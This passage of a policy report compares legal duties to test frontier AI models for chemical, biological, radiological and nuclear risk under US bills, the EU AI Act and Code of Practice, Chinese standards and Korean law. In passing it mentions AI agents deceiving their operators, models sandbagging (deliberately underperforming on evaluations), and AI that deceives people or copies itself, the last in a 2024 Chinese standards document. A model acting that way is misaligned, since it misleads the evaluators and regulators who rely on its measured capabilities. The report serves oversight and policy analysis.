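| CBRN named | No, only "weaponization" | Chemical, biological and radiological | All four | Biological and nuclear, in Cruz's account | Biological and nuclear, as an aide's examples |
| Does release depend on the result? | No, only on taking part | Generally yes, unless the NSA is late | No, but the government can order a halt | Government could block a release | Undecided |
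| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | None reported | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an order | Undecided | Undecided |
| Status in early December 2026 | Pending in Senate committee | Pending in two House committees | Pending in House committee, under revision | Talks, no text | Principles, no text |
| Level | 5 | 6, with a time limit | 3 for large developers, 5 for the largest, with a weak form of 6 | 6, if the reported terms hold | 5 |

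Other bills deal with the same dangers but would not make CBRN tests compulsory. The House Science Committee's (2026) draft version of H.R. 9363 names all four CBRN risks but relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would rely mainly on orders from the Department of Homeland Security to shut down or slow dangerous models, though companies would also have to report incidents (Politico, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

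### Should the government run the tests?

Gottheimer mainly argues that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. This argument is nearly decisive for nuclear weapons, because the design data are secret. Cantwell's aide made a similar point about biological and nuclear weapons, but suggested that third parties could test whether AI agents deceive their operators. The argument is weaker for biology, where a private group produced the VCT and many of the relevant experts work in universities.

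Supporters also doubt that voluntary cooperation will last. In a June statement, the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer praised the collaboration with the government that followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, but warned that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm." A compulsory test would cover companies that refuse to cooperate, whose results probably matter most. It would also give every developer the same test, so the public would not have to compare scores from tests that the companies chose.

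Opponents can argue first that reviews would delay releases. A developer that releases several models a year could spend much of the year waiting. Reviews might even delay safety improvements, if a version with better filters counted as a substantial modification.

Limited capacity makes the delay worse. CAISI is already small, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the Energy Department a large new job with no new money. Congress could fix this by paying for more staff. A June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

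A spy or a careless contractor could also leak the weights of every frontier model if the Energy Department held them all. Testers can reduce this risk by working on the developer's own computers, but S. 2938 would let the department ask for the weights.

The most serious objection is that officials who can block a model because of its biology scores can also delay one whose maker has annoyed the president, and classified test results would make that hard to prove. The events of June 2026 and the White House's reported request that CAISI's staff report to it informally make this more than a theoretical worry. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection by requiring written findings, expiry dates and a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. But courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, and several weeks off the market can badly harm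 a company.

These objections apply mainly to the power to block a release, and much less to testing itself. S. 2938 would require developers to have their models tested but let them decide whether to release them. That would remove most of the scope for political favouritism, but a developer could still release a model after an alarming result.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has suggested a middle course, according to CNA's May 2026 report *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The group urged the administration to test new models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons, and to withhold government contracts from companies whose models fail. Those companies could still sell the failed models to the public. The group also wanted Congress to create a permanent enforcement office.

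### What federal law can do to state law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can therefore displace state AI laws, either by saying so in a statute or by passing rules that a company cannot follow without breaking the state's. An executive order cannot do this on its own. The president can tell federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but the law stays in force unless a judge blocks it. A federal agency can override state rules only if Congress has given it that power.

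ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) describes Trump's order of 11 December 2025 as directing agencies to challenge state laws that he said impede AI development. The order created a Justice Department task force to bring lawsuits, and told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome and to attach conditions to some broadband grants. It did not repeal any state law, so a developer that stopped assessing CBRN risk because of the order would still be breaking California's SB 53.

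Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A state could argue that "new" excludes duties that already existed when the federal act passed, and a sponsor's summary would not settle the question.

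The clause also may not stop states from requiring CBRN testing. All three areas concern what a developer discloses, what outsiders check or what the developer reports after an incident. A state law that ordered developers to run a set biological test themselves and keep the results on file would not clearly fall into any of them. Developers would argue that such a law conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, and the drafters probably did not intend to allow it. On its wording alone, though, section 9 overrides the disclosure duties states have already passed more clearly than it would block testing duties, which states have not yet passed.

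Supporters of a single national standard say that varying state rules would burden companies without making anyone safer. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", and Rep. Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, has argued that 50 different laws would put the United States behind China. The argument is weaker while the three existing state laws are so similar, but it would become stronger if each state began to require its own virology test.

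As introduced, the bill would prevent states from adding to the federal duties in the areas it covers. Trahan has been working on a new draft. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that this draft would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

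The choice between a federal ceiling and a federal floor could decide whether any American law requires a CBRN test. Under a ceiling, a weak federal act could leave the country with weaker requirements than the states now impose, and only Congress could fix that. Under a floor, a state could require an outside evaluator to test models for biological risk even if Congress did not. Someone would still have to decide whether the state or federal law is stricter, which is hard when one has tougher audits and the other faster reporting. The June draft tried another compromise, a ceiling that would have expired after three years, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no time limit.

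### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, so her framework for government testing could become the committee's starting point. Thune will no longer control the Senate's agenda, so Democratic leaders would have to bring any deal from his talks to a vote.

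Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in the House. Crowell & Moring reports that he wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed that NIST lead a process to test and verify models. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members, with leaders from both parties.

The Democrats' new majorities cannot pass a testing law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Trump can also veto a bill, and he rejected mandatory licensing for new models in his June order. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat.

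Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. If some of those states pass frontier AI laws, Congress will have more than three state statutes to consider when it takes up preemption again.

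## What does the European Union's AI Act require?

The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in the European Union to test them for large-scale risks, but none of its articles mentions CBRN weapons. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commit to running CBRN evaluations on their models. Companies can decline to sign, but they must still test for large-scale risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

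### Law in every member state without a national statute

The AI Act is a regulation, which under the EU's treaties is binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state. National courts therefore apply it as they would a national statute, although their parliaments have not passed it. If a national law conflicts with a regulation, the court must disregard the national law. A directive, the EU's other main type of legislation, sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own law. The Act's duty to test AI models therefore applies in Germany even if no German statute contains it.

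National governments must appoint authorities to supervise some uses of AI covered by the Act, such as hiring software, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms this in a recital. These rules apply to any "provider", meaning a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers.

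### Which models and which risks the Act covers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies only to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to, for example, public health or public security. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the developer to the businesses and people who use the model.

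Help with a biological weapon easily fits most of this definition, because an epidemic would harm public health and every product built on the model could offer the same help. The word "specific" is more open to argument. If much weaker models already gave the same help, a provider could say that the risk was not specific to advanced ones. The definition therefore implies a comparison with weaker models, much as California's exclusion for public information implies a comparison with public sources.

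A model can come under Article 55 in two ways, one of which is by having high-impact capabilities. Article 51 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The European Commission describes this figure as under review and can change it without a new act of the EU legislature. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

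The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This could matter for biology, where a model might be dangerous without an enormous training run. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs to consider. But the model must be general-purpose, so a tool that only designs proteins would probably fall outside these rules, however capable it was. The US executive order of 2023 had a lower threshold meant for such tools.

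According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the Act's enforcement, open-source models have some exemptions from documentation duties, but these do not apply to models with systemic risk.

### Only a recital names CBRN risk

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate a model and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks, but it does not mention CBRN weapons. In the Act's articles and annexes, the word "nuclear" appears only in Annex II, which lists trafficking in nuclear materials among the crimes that can justify police use of live facial recognition.

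*Recital 110* of the AI Act states that "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention to" several dangers, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It gives the example of lower barriers to developing or acquiring weapons.

In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a law's preamble, which contains its recitals, has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Recital 110 therefore places no legal duty on providers. But courts use recitals to interpret unclear terms, and "systemic risk" is one of them. If a provider claimed that a model's ability to guide someone through making a nerve agent was not a systemic risk, the recital would be strong evidence against that claim. A European Commission question-and-answer page also gives lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons as an example of a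 systemic risk.

Article 55 probably requires a provider to consider CBRN risk, and to test for it if the model could plausibly pose it. As with California's SB 53, it is unclear whether the duty applies to each of the four risks separately. If a provider tested for only some of them, the Commission would have to challenge that choice on the facts of the case.

Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first placing on the market, but Article 55 does not state that a provider must evaluate its model before release. A provider that released first and tested later would still risk breaching Article 55, because the article requires it to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from placing the model on the market.

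### How the Code leads to a CBRN test

Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models, to encourage codes of practice that take "international approaches" into account. Recital 110 uses the same phrase when it introduces CBRN risk, and the Code cites both passages when it makes assessing that risk compulsory. Independent experts wrote the Code over about nine months. Its other two chapters cover transparency and copyright.

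Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a signatory first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risks, then identifies the risks of a particular model. Under Measure 2.1, signatories "will identify" both the risks that their own review of the model turns up and "the specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4", which are CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. In Commitment 3, they commit to "analysing each identified systemic risk". Signatories must therefore analyse CBRN risk even if they think it is small. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the chapter as requiring signatories always to assess the four risks.

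The appendix's description of CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks. It includes models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the harm they could do. A model that helped a trained virologist make a pathogen more dangerous would therefore fall under this description even if it was useless to a novice.

A signatory must develop scenarios for each risk and model how the harm could occur. For biology, a scenario might follow someone with basic laboratory training who uses the AI model to choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it and release it. The developer would identify the stages at which this person would probably fail alone and estimate how much the AI model helps at each. This should affect which tests the developer chooses, because a virology quiz is of little use if the main obstacle is obtaining the pathogen.

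Measure 3.2 commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", which must include some open-ended testing. Signatories can choose among methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. They can also use proxy evaluations for classified material, which would let a developer test for nuclear risk with questions that resemble secret knowledge without containing it. Appendix 3 requires signatories to bring out the model's full capabilities, guard against sandbagging (the model deliberately underperforming) and match the effort a realistic attacker would make. They must also test whether their safeguards work.

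Because the chapter treats CBRN as a single risk, it is somewhat unclear how far the testing must extend. Its description joins the four fields with "and", so an analysis that omitted radiological weapons would be incomplete. But the chapter does not expressly require an evaluation in each field, and a developer could put nearly all its effort into biology, as developers' public reports suggest they already do.

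Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception seems most likely to apply to nuclear testing, because few outsiders have both the clearance and the technical skill.

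**Acceptance criteria.** The signatory estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, in numbers or in words. For CBRN risk, it must also define measurable capability tiers, similar to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must justify why the risk is acceptable under these tiers and leave a safety margin, for example in case its tests underestimate the model's capabilities.

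Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with a release if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then assess it again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a summary by a Dutch advisory organisation, notes that the process applies to each major decision, including large training runs and releases.

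By the time it places the model on the market, the signatory must give the AI Office a model report that explains its decision. The report covers the evaluations and their results, and includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs and any available reports from external evaluators. A signatory acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim one first. Signatories must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

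Signatories send the report to the AI Office unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. An American developer might have to withhold some nuclear results, because US law restricts sharing weapon design data with foreigners. Signatories can release a model without waiting for the Office's approval. They need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

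### What signing changes

In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site about the Act, the experts who led the Code's drafting call it a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. A signatory that skips a CBRN evaluation breaks its commitment, but the Commission could fine it only for breaching the Act, and the signatory could still try to show that it had met Article 55 in another way. Following the Code is not a complete defence either, because its opening states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

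Signing the Code still has practical value. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code an adequate way to comply. Companies that do not sign must justify their own methods, and the Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code. A non-signatory with no CBRN evaluation would then have to explain why it lacks one.

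Arab 48 reports that by October 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

When the European Commission (2025) published its list of signatories in August 2025, xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. For CBRN testing, this has the same effect as signing the whole Code. Meta had refused to sign any of it, and no large Chinese developer was on the list. Companies can join later, so the Commission's current list may differ.

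### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission received its new powers on 2 August and began using them within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, dates them to 29 August. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

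According to Mondaq, some of the most advanced developers received requests about safety and security, including independent external evaluations, while more than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright and training data. If that is right, far fewer than 30 companies had to answer questions relevant to CBRN risk, although press reports often describe the exercise as a safety review of more than 30 companies. The Swiss report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

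The requests were titled "Simple request for information". The amended Act lets companies ignore simple requests about some AI products, but Article 91, which covers requests about general-purpose models, does not distinguish simple requests from other requests. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. Arab 48 notes that a request does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that current risks were mainly in cybersecurity but warned that powerful models could later help people develop biological weapons, cash.ch reported. She also said that companies should not put a system on the market if they consider it very dangerous.

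If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 experts. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to run the tests. It could therefore order a CBRN test of a particular model even if the developer considered its own tests sufficient.

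*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Unlike a licensing system, Article 92 does not require developers to submit each new model or wait for a result.

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission demand mitigation. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

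The Commission needs specialists to use these powers well. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. Its call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety includes one contract for CBRN risk and, according to a European Commission FAQ, another for the safety and security of AI agents. These contracts give the Office expertise and evaluation tools but don't require developers to do anything. Nuclear weapons remain a special problem because France is the only EU member that has them and the Commission has no equivalent of the US agency that helped Anthropic.

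Under Article 111(3), providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which came out in the first half of 2025, but not to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. The later deadline has little effect on today's strongest models, though it covers older open models that people can still download and modify.

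### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, the Commission's powers over models, the fines, or the 2027 deadline for older models. The postponement is therefore no reason to think that the testing duty has been delayed.

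One amendment does affect the Code by removing the Commission's power, under the original Article 56(6), to approve a code formally and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Such approval might have extended the CBRN commitments to companies that had not signed. The new version instead requires the Commission to assess whether codes are adequate and publish its conclusion. According to a recital, codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company has complied.

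The amendment left a loose end, because Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code. According to the same recital, providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, so the leftover word probably makes no practical difference. (The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, apparently by mistake for Article 55(2).)

If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, Article 56(9) also allows the Commission to bind every provider to common rules for implementing Article 55. Those rules could conceivably prescribe a CBRN test. But Article 56(9) was written with the Code's 2025 deadline in mind, and a company might argue that the Commission cannot use it years after endorsing the Code.

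### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The Code lets developers set their own acceptance criteria, and this is its main weakness as a safety rule. Two signatories could get identical results on the same virology test and reach opposite decisions about release. A developer under commercial pressure could also set its tiers so high that no planned model would reach them. The Code requires developers to include a tier that the model has not reached, but this does not prevent the problem, because a developer whose model reaches the top tier can add another above it. The Code also does not make any particular tier a limit on release.

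The Code's defenders can reply, as SB 53's can, that there was no agreed limit on CBRN risk to include. The Code instead requires developers to state their criteria in measurable terms and justify them to a regulator that sees the evidence. The AI Office can compare companies' reports and ask why one company tolerates a capability that the others treat as dangerous. Under Article 93, the Commission can act on its own view of the risk, even if the developer disagrees.

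This reply convincingly explains why the Code contains no number, but it is less convincing about whether the Commission will challenge a developer's criteria in practice, since most of the evidence is confidential and the powers are only a few months old. A developer that sets lenient tiers takes a legal risk. The size of that risk depends on whether the AI Office has enough biologists and chemists to contest a technical argument, and enough political support to keep a popular model off the market.

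### Placing the European rules on the six levels

| Source of the duty | Whom it covers | Least that it requires on CBRN risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Every provider of a model with systemic risk | Test the model for systemic risks by methods it can defend, then assess and mitigate them | Between 3 and 4 |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories, as their chosen way to comply | Run CBRN evaluations, usually with outside evaluators, and release only if the risk meets the signatory's own criteria | Between 3 and 4, with most of 5 and a weak form of 6 |
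| AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | Any provider whose model the Commission decides to evaluate | Give access for the Commission's tests, and mitigate the risk or withdraw the model if told to | 5 in individual cases, and 6 if the Commission acts on the result |

Article 55 falls short of level 4 because it lets providers choose their own CBRN tests, and no harmonised European standard for CBRN evaluations appears to exist yet. Even if standards bodies wrote one, providers could use different tests and justify them to the Commission.

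## What do China, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and other countries require?

China specifies tests for public AI services in more detail than the American and European laws do, including the number of questions and the pass mark. But the tests check for politically forbidden, discriminatory and otherwise unlawful content, and none is specifically about CBRN weapons. A sentence in a 2024 document told companies to pay attention to biological and chemical weapons, but the national standard developed from that document omits the sentence. South Korea requires developers of the largest AI systems to assess and reduce risks, without naming CBRN weapons. Japan and the United Kingdom have government institutes that test models if the developer agrees.

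### How binding each kind of Chinese text is

China's national legislature passes laws, the State Council issues administrative regulations, and ministries and other departments issue measures. All three bind companies, and laws rank above the other two. National standards marked "GB" are also mandatory, while those marked "GB/T" are recommended, which means the state encourages companies to follow them but does not require it.

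A committee called TC260 drafts most of the standards on AI safety. It also publishes technical documents, which are quicker to produce than national standards and have less formal status. Policy frameworks describe how officials and their advisers see a problem and are not binding.

| Kind of text | Example | Does it bind companies? | What it contains on CBRN misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Yes | No duty to test AI models for it |
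| Departmental measure | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Yes | A ban on content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, with no mention of these weapons |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI content | Yes | Nothing |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025, on the safety of generative AI services | Not by itself | Nothing specific |
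| TC260 technical document | TC260-003 (2024), on the same subject | Not by itself | An instruction to pay attention to biological and chemical weapons |
| Policy framework | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | No | A description of the risk and a recommendation on training data |

In these examples, only the texts with the least legal force mention the weapons. China has no comprehensive AI law, which might have included binding rules on them. China Briefing (2026), a business advisory publication, reports that China dropped such a law from its 2025 legislative agenda and chose to use pilots, standards and narrower rules.

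### The 2024 sentence on biological and chemical weapons

Section 4 of TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) tells companies to watch for long-term risks from generative AI and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. They should also "focus on" (重点关注) the risk that someone uses generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The sentence does not mention radiological or nuclear weapons.

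This sentence uses 应, roughly "shall", which marks requirements in Chinese standards, rather than 宜, roughly "should", which marks recommendations. But the document requires only attention. A company could comply by discussing biological weapons at a meeting, without testing the model, writing an assessment or keeping a record.

The document's layout weakens the weapons sentence further. A company that registers a service with the authorities must assess it and submit a report. TC260 requires the assessment to cover every clause in sections 5 to 8, but the weapons sentence is in section 4. A company could therefore submit a complete report without mentioning pathogens or nerve agents.

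Sections 5 to 8 rely on a list of 31 risks in an appendix, and weapons are not on it. The list covers eight kinds of content that violate "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, as well as discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of personal rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services. Instructions for making a nerve agent could arguably count as content that endangers national security, or fall under a catch-all item for other content that the law prohibits. A cautious company might therefore include questions about such weapons in its tests, but the document contains no instruction to do so.

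### What happened to the sentence in 2025

China issued the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. It is based on the 2024 document, according to CSET's translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology*. The two share much of their text, including the list of 31 risks.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) drops the earlier sentence on weapons and has no equivalent of the old section 4. It does not name biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons anywhere. It also omits the earlier warnings about AI that deceives people or copies itself.

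The standard gives no reason. One plausible explanation is that its second appendix sets out how to check each requirement, with a method, an expected result and a verdict of "conforms" or "does not conform". An assessor can check whether a company has a library of 10,000 forbidden keywords, but not whether it has paid enough attention to biological weapons. A policy framework published five months later covers the subject at greater length, which suggests that officials were still worried about it.

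The standard's preface does not say that it replaces TC260-003, so the 2024 sentence may still formally be in effect. For a new service, though, the national standard is the more natural reference because its introduction says it supports registration, testing and assessment. Anyone who cites the 2024 sentence as China's current rule on CBRN weapons should at least mention that the later standard omits it.

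### Set tests on other subjects

Unlike SB 53 and the EU AI Act, the Chinese texts specify a test. Under the 2025 standard, at least 90% of a model's answers in a sample must contain none of the 31 risks. To measure this, the appendix suggests that the company build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each kind of political or discriminatory content and at least 20 on each of the other risks, and update it every month. The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random. People check the answers in one test, and software checks them in another.

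A separate test measures refusals. The company draws at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. The model should also refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass by building a model that refuses everything.

The Standardization Administration of China could add CBRN weapons to the list as a 32nd risk without inventing a new method. The procedure would then come close to level 4 on the scale used here, although companies would still write their own questions. Officials would learn little about uplift from the results, because the tests measure safeguards, not capability.

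The pass marks would also be too loose for weapons. Suppose a company added 50 weapons questions to a bank of 2,000. About 25 would turn up in a sample of 1,000, and the model could answer all of them dangerously and still score 97.5%. The refusal test has the same weakness. With 20 weapons questions in a bank of 500, about 12 would turn up in a sample of 300, and a model that answered all 12 could still refuse 96% of the sample. A pooled score makes some sense for offensive remarks, where one more or less matters little, but CBRN weapons would need a separate pass mark.

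The standard applies the 90% mark to the model's output before any further processing, so a company cannot rely on an output filter to pass. This feature would carry over well.

### How registration makes a recommended standard compulsory

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the binding Interim Measures with six other departments in July 2023. Article 17 applies to generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities, which is similar to registering. The Measures do not specify what a security assessment should contain.

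TC260's document supplied the content of the assessment in Article 17. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as setting a clear standard for that assessment. A company that ignored it would still have had to give the regulator an assessment and explain why it had used different criteria from other companies. The national standard now supports the same process. China Briefing notes that regulators often use recommended standards to judge compliance with binding laws, and that state-owned companies may also include them in their tenders.

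Registration is routine for Chinese developers. More than 700 generative AI models had registered by the end of 2025, and another 48 services registered in March 2026, according to China Briefing. Consultants reportedly charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) to handle a filing.

Under the 2024 document, a company may assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assesses itself, at least three people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative and whoever is responsible for the legal part of the assessment. The signatures make it harder for senior managers to claim later that they didn't know about a problem. A company can also report that it does not meet a clause, if it explains why. It may show that another method is equally safe, much as a company in Europe can show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

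It is uncertain how strictly the regulator applies these measures. CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, wrote in an accompanying note that it is unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

Registration in China can enforce only what is in the standard. It pressures companies to test for subversive or discriminatory content, but not specifically for CBRN capability. China broadly requires safety testing before an AI service reaches the public, but this need not include testing for biological weapons capability.

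The system also leaves out some of the models that matter most for CBRN risk. The 2025 standard covers services that companies offer to the public through a user interface or an API. It would not cover a specialised biology model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Going by the definition's wording, it may also not cover publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, which is how Chinese developers release many of their strongest models. The rules would apply to a business that built a public chatbot on a downloaded model, but not to a person who ran the model at home.

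### What Framework 2.0 recommends

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the CAC's guidance. It covers weapons in much more detail than the 2024 sentence. In their Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) stress that the framework is not a binding regulatory document.

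The framework warns of a loss of control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The official English wording names missiles but not radiological weapons, so "CBRN" is only an approximate summary. According to a passage quoted in the state newspaper China Daily, training data may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and some systems can look up more while they answer. Extremists or terrorists could use both to learn how to design, make and use the weapons.

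Developers are advised to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. This is a mitigation that a developer could carry out without testing the model. It is also incomplete, because a model that was not trained on a paper about toxins could still find it through a search tool.

Open models further complicate the recommendation because someone who downloads one can train it on the omitted material. The framework states that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposes stronger assessment of flaws that spread from open models to products built on them, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

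The framework's call for "establishing an AI safety assessment system" is the closest it comes to a testing requirement, but the call is addressed to China's institutions as a whole and does not require companies to run any tests.

Sheehan and Singer give reasons to expect binding rules to follow. They judge that the framework is mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers, not foreign diplomats, and that China tends to turn such guidance into standards faster than the United States does. The framework's first version came out in September 2024. Four months later TC260 had a draft plan for the necessary standards, and by autumn 2025 some standards on labelling AI content were in effect. One of them is mandatory, according to a vendor's guide, Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards*.

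Labelling rules may not be a good guide to rules on weapons risks, though. A regulator can see whether a video has a label, but a CBRN test needs biologists, secure facilities and some agreement on what to measure. Sheehan and Singer themselves wrote in October 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks, and that its binding AI rules had so far been driven by control of political content, a priority they expected to last.

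### The grading standard drafted in 2026

Framework 2.0 also proposed sorting AI risks into five grades, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade would depend on where an AI system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for this grading ten days after the framework came out, and published a draft for comment on 15 July 2026.

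The draft calls for developers and operators of AI applications to grade each one by the likelihood and severity of harm. A duty to do this for the risk of weapons misuse would be at level 3. China Briefing lists the draft's five areas of risk as cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. Its summary does not mention CBRN weapons, which could fit under the physical world. The detailed lists in the draft's appendix should show whether TC260 put them there.

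The draft is a recommended standard. It covers applications rather than the models underneath them, so a hospital chatbot and a research assistant built on the same model could receive different grades. China Briefing suggests that the grades could later become the basis for binding duties, such as stricter filing or licensing for applications with the most serious grades. China Briefing also gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and remarks on how long that is. The year is probably an error for 2026, since 13 September 2026 would be exactly 60 days after publication.

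### South Korea's duty to assess and mitigate

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Unlike the Chinese texts, it places a binding duty on developers based on the amount of computing used to train an AI system. Under Article 32, developers of systems above a threshold set by presidential decree must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

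The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as California and New York do. A model above the threshold is covered only if it also meets conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. The act applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market or Korean users.

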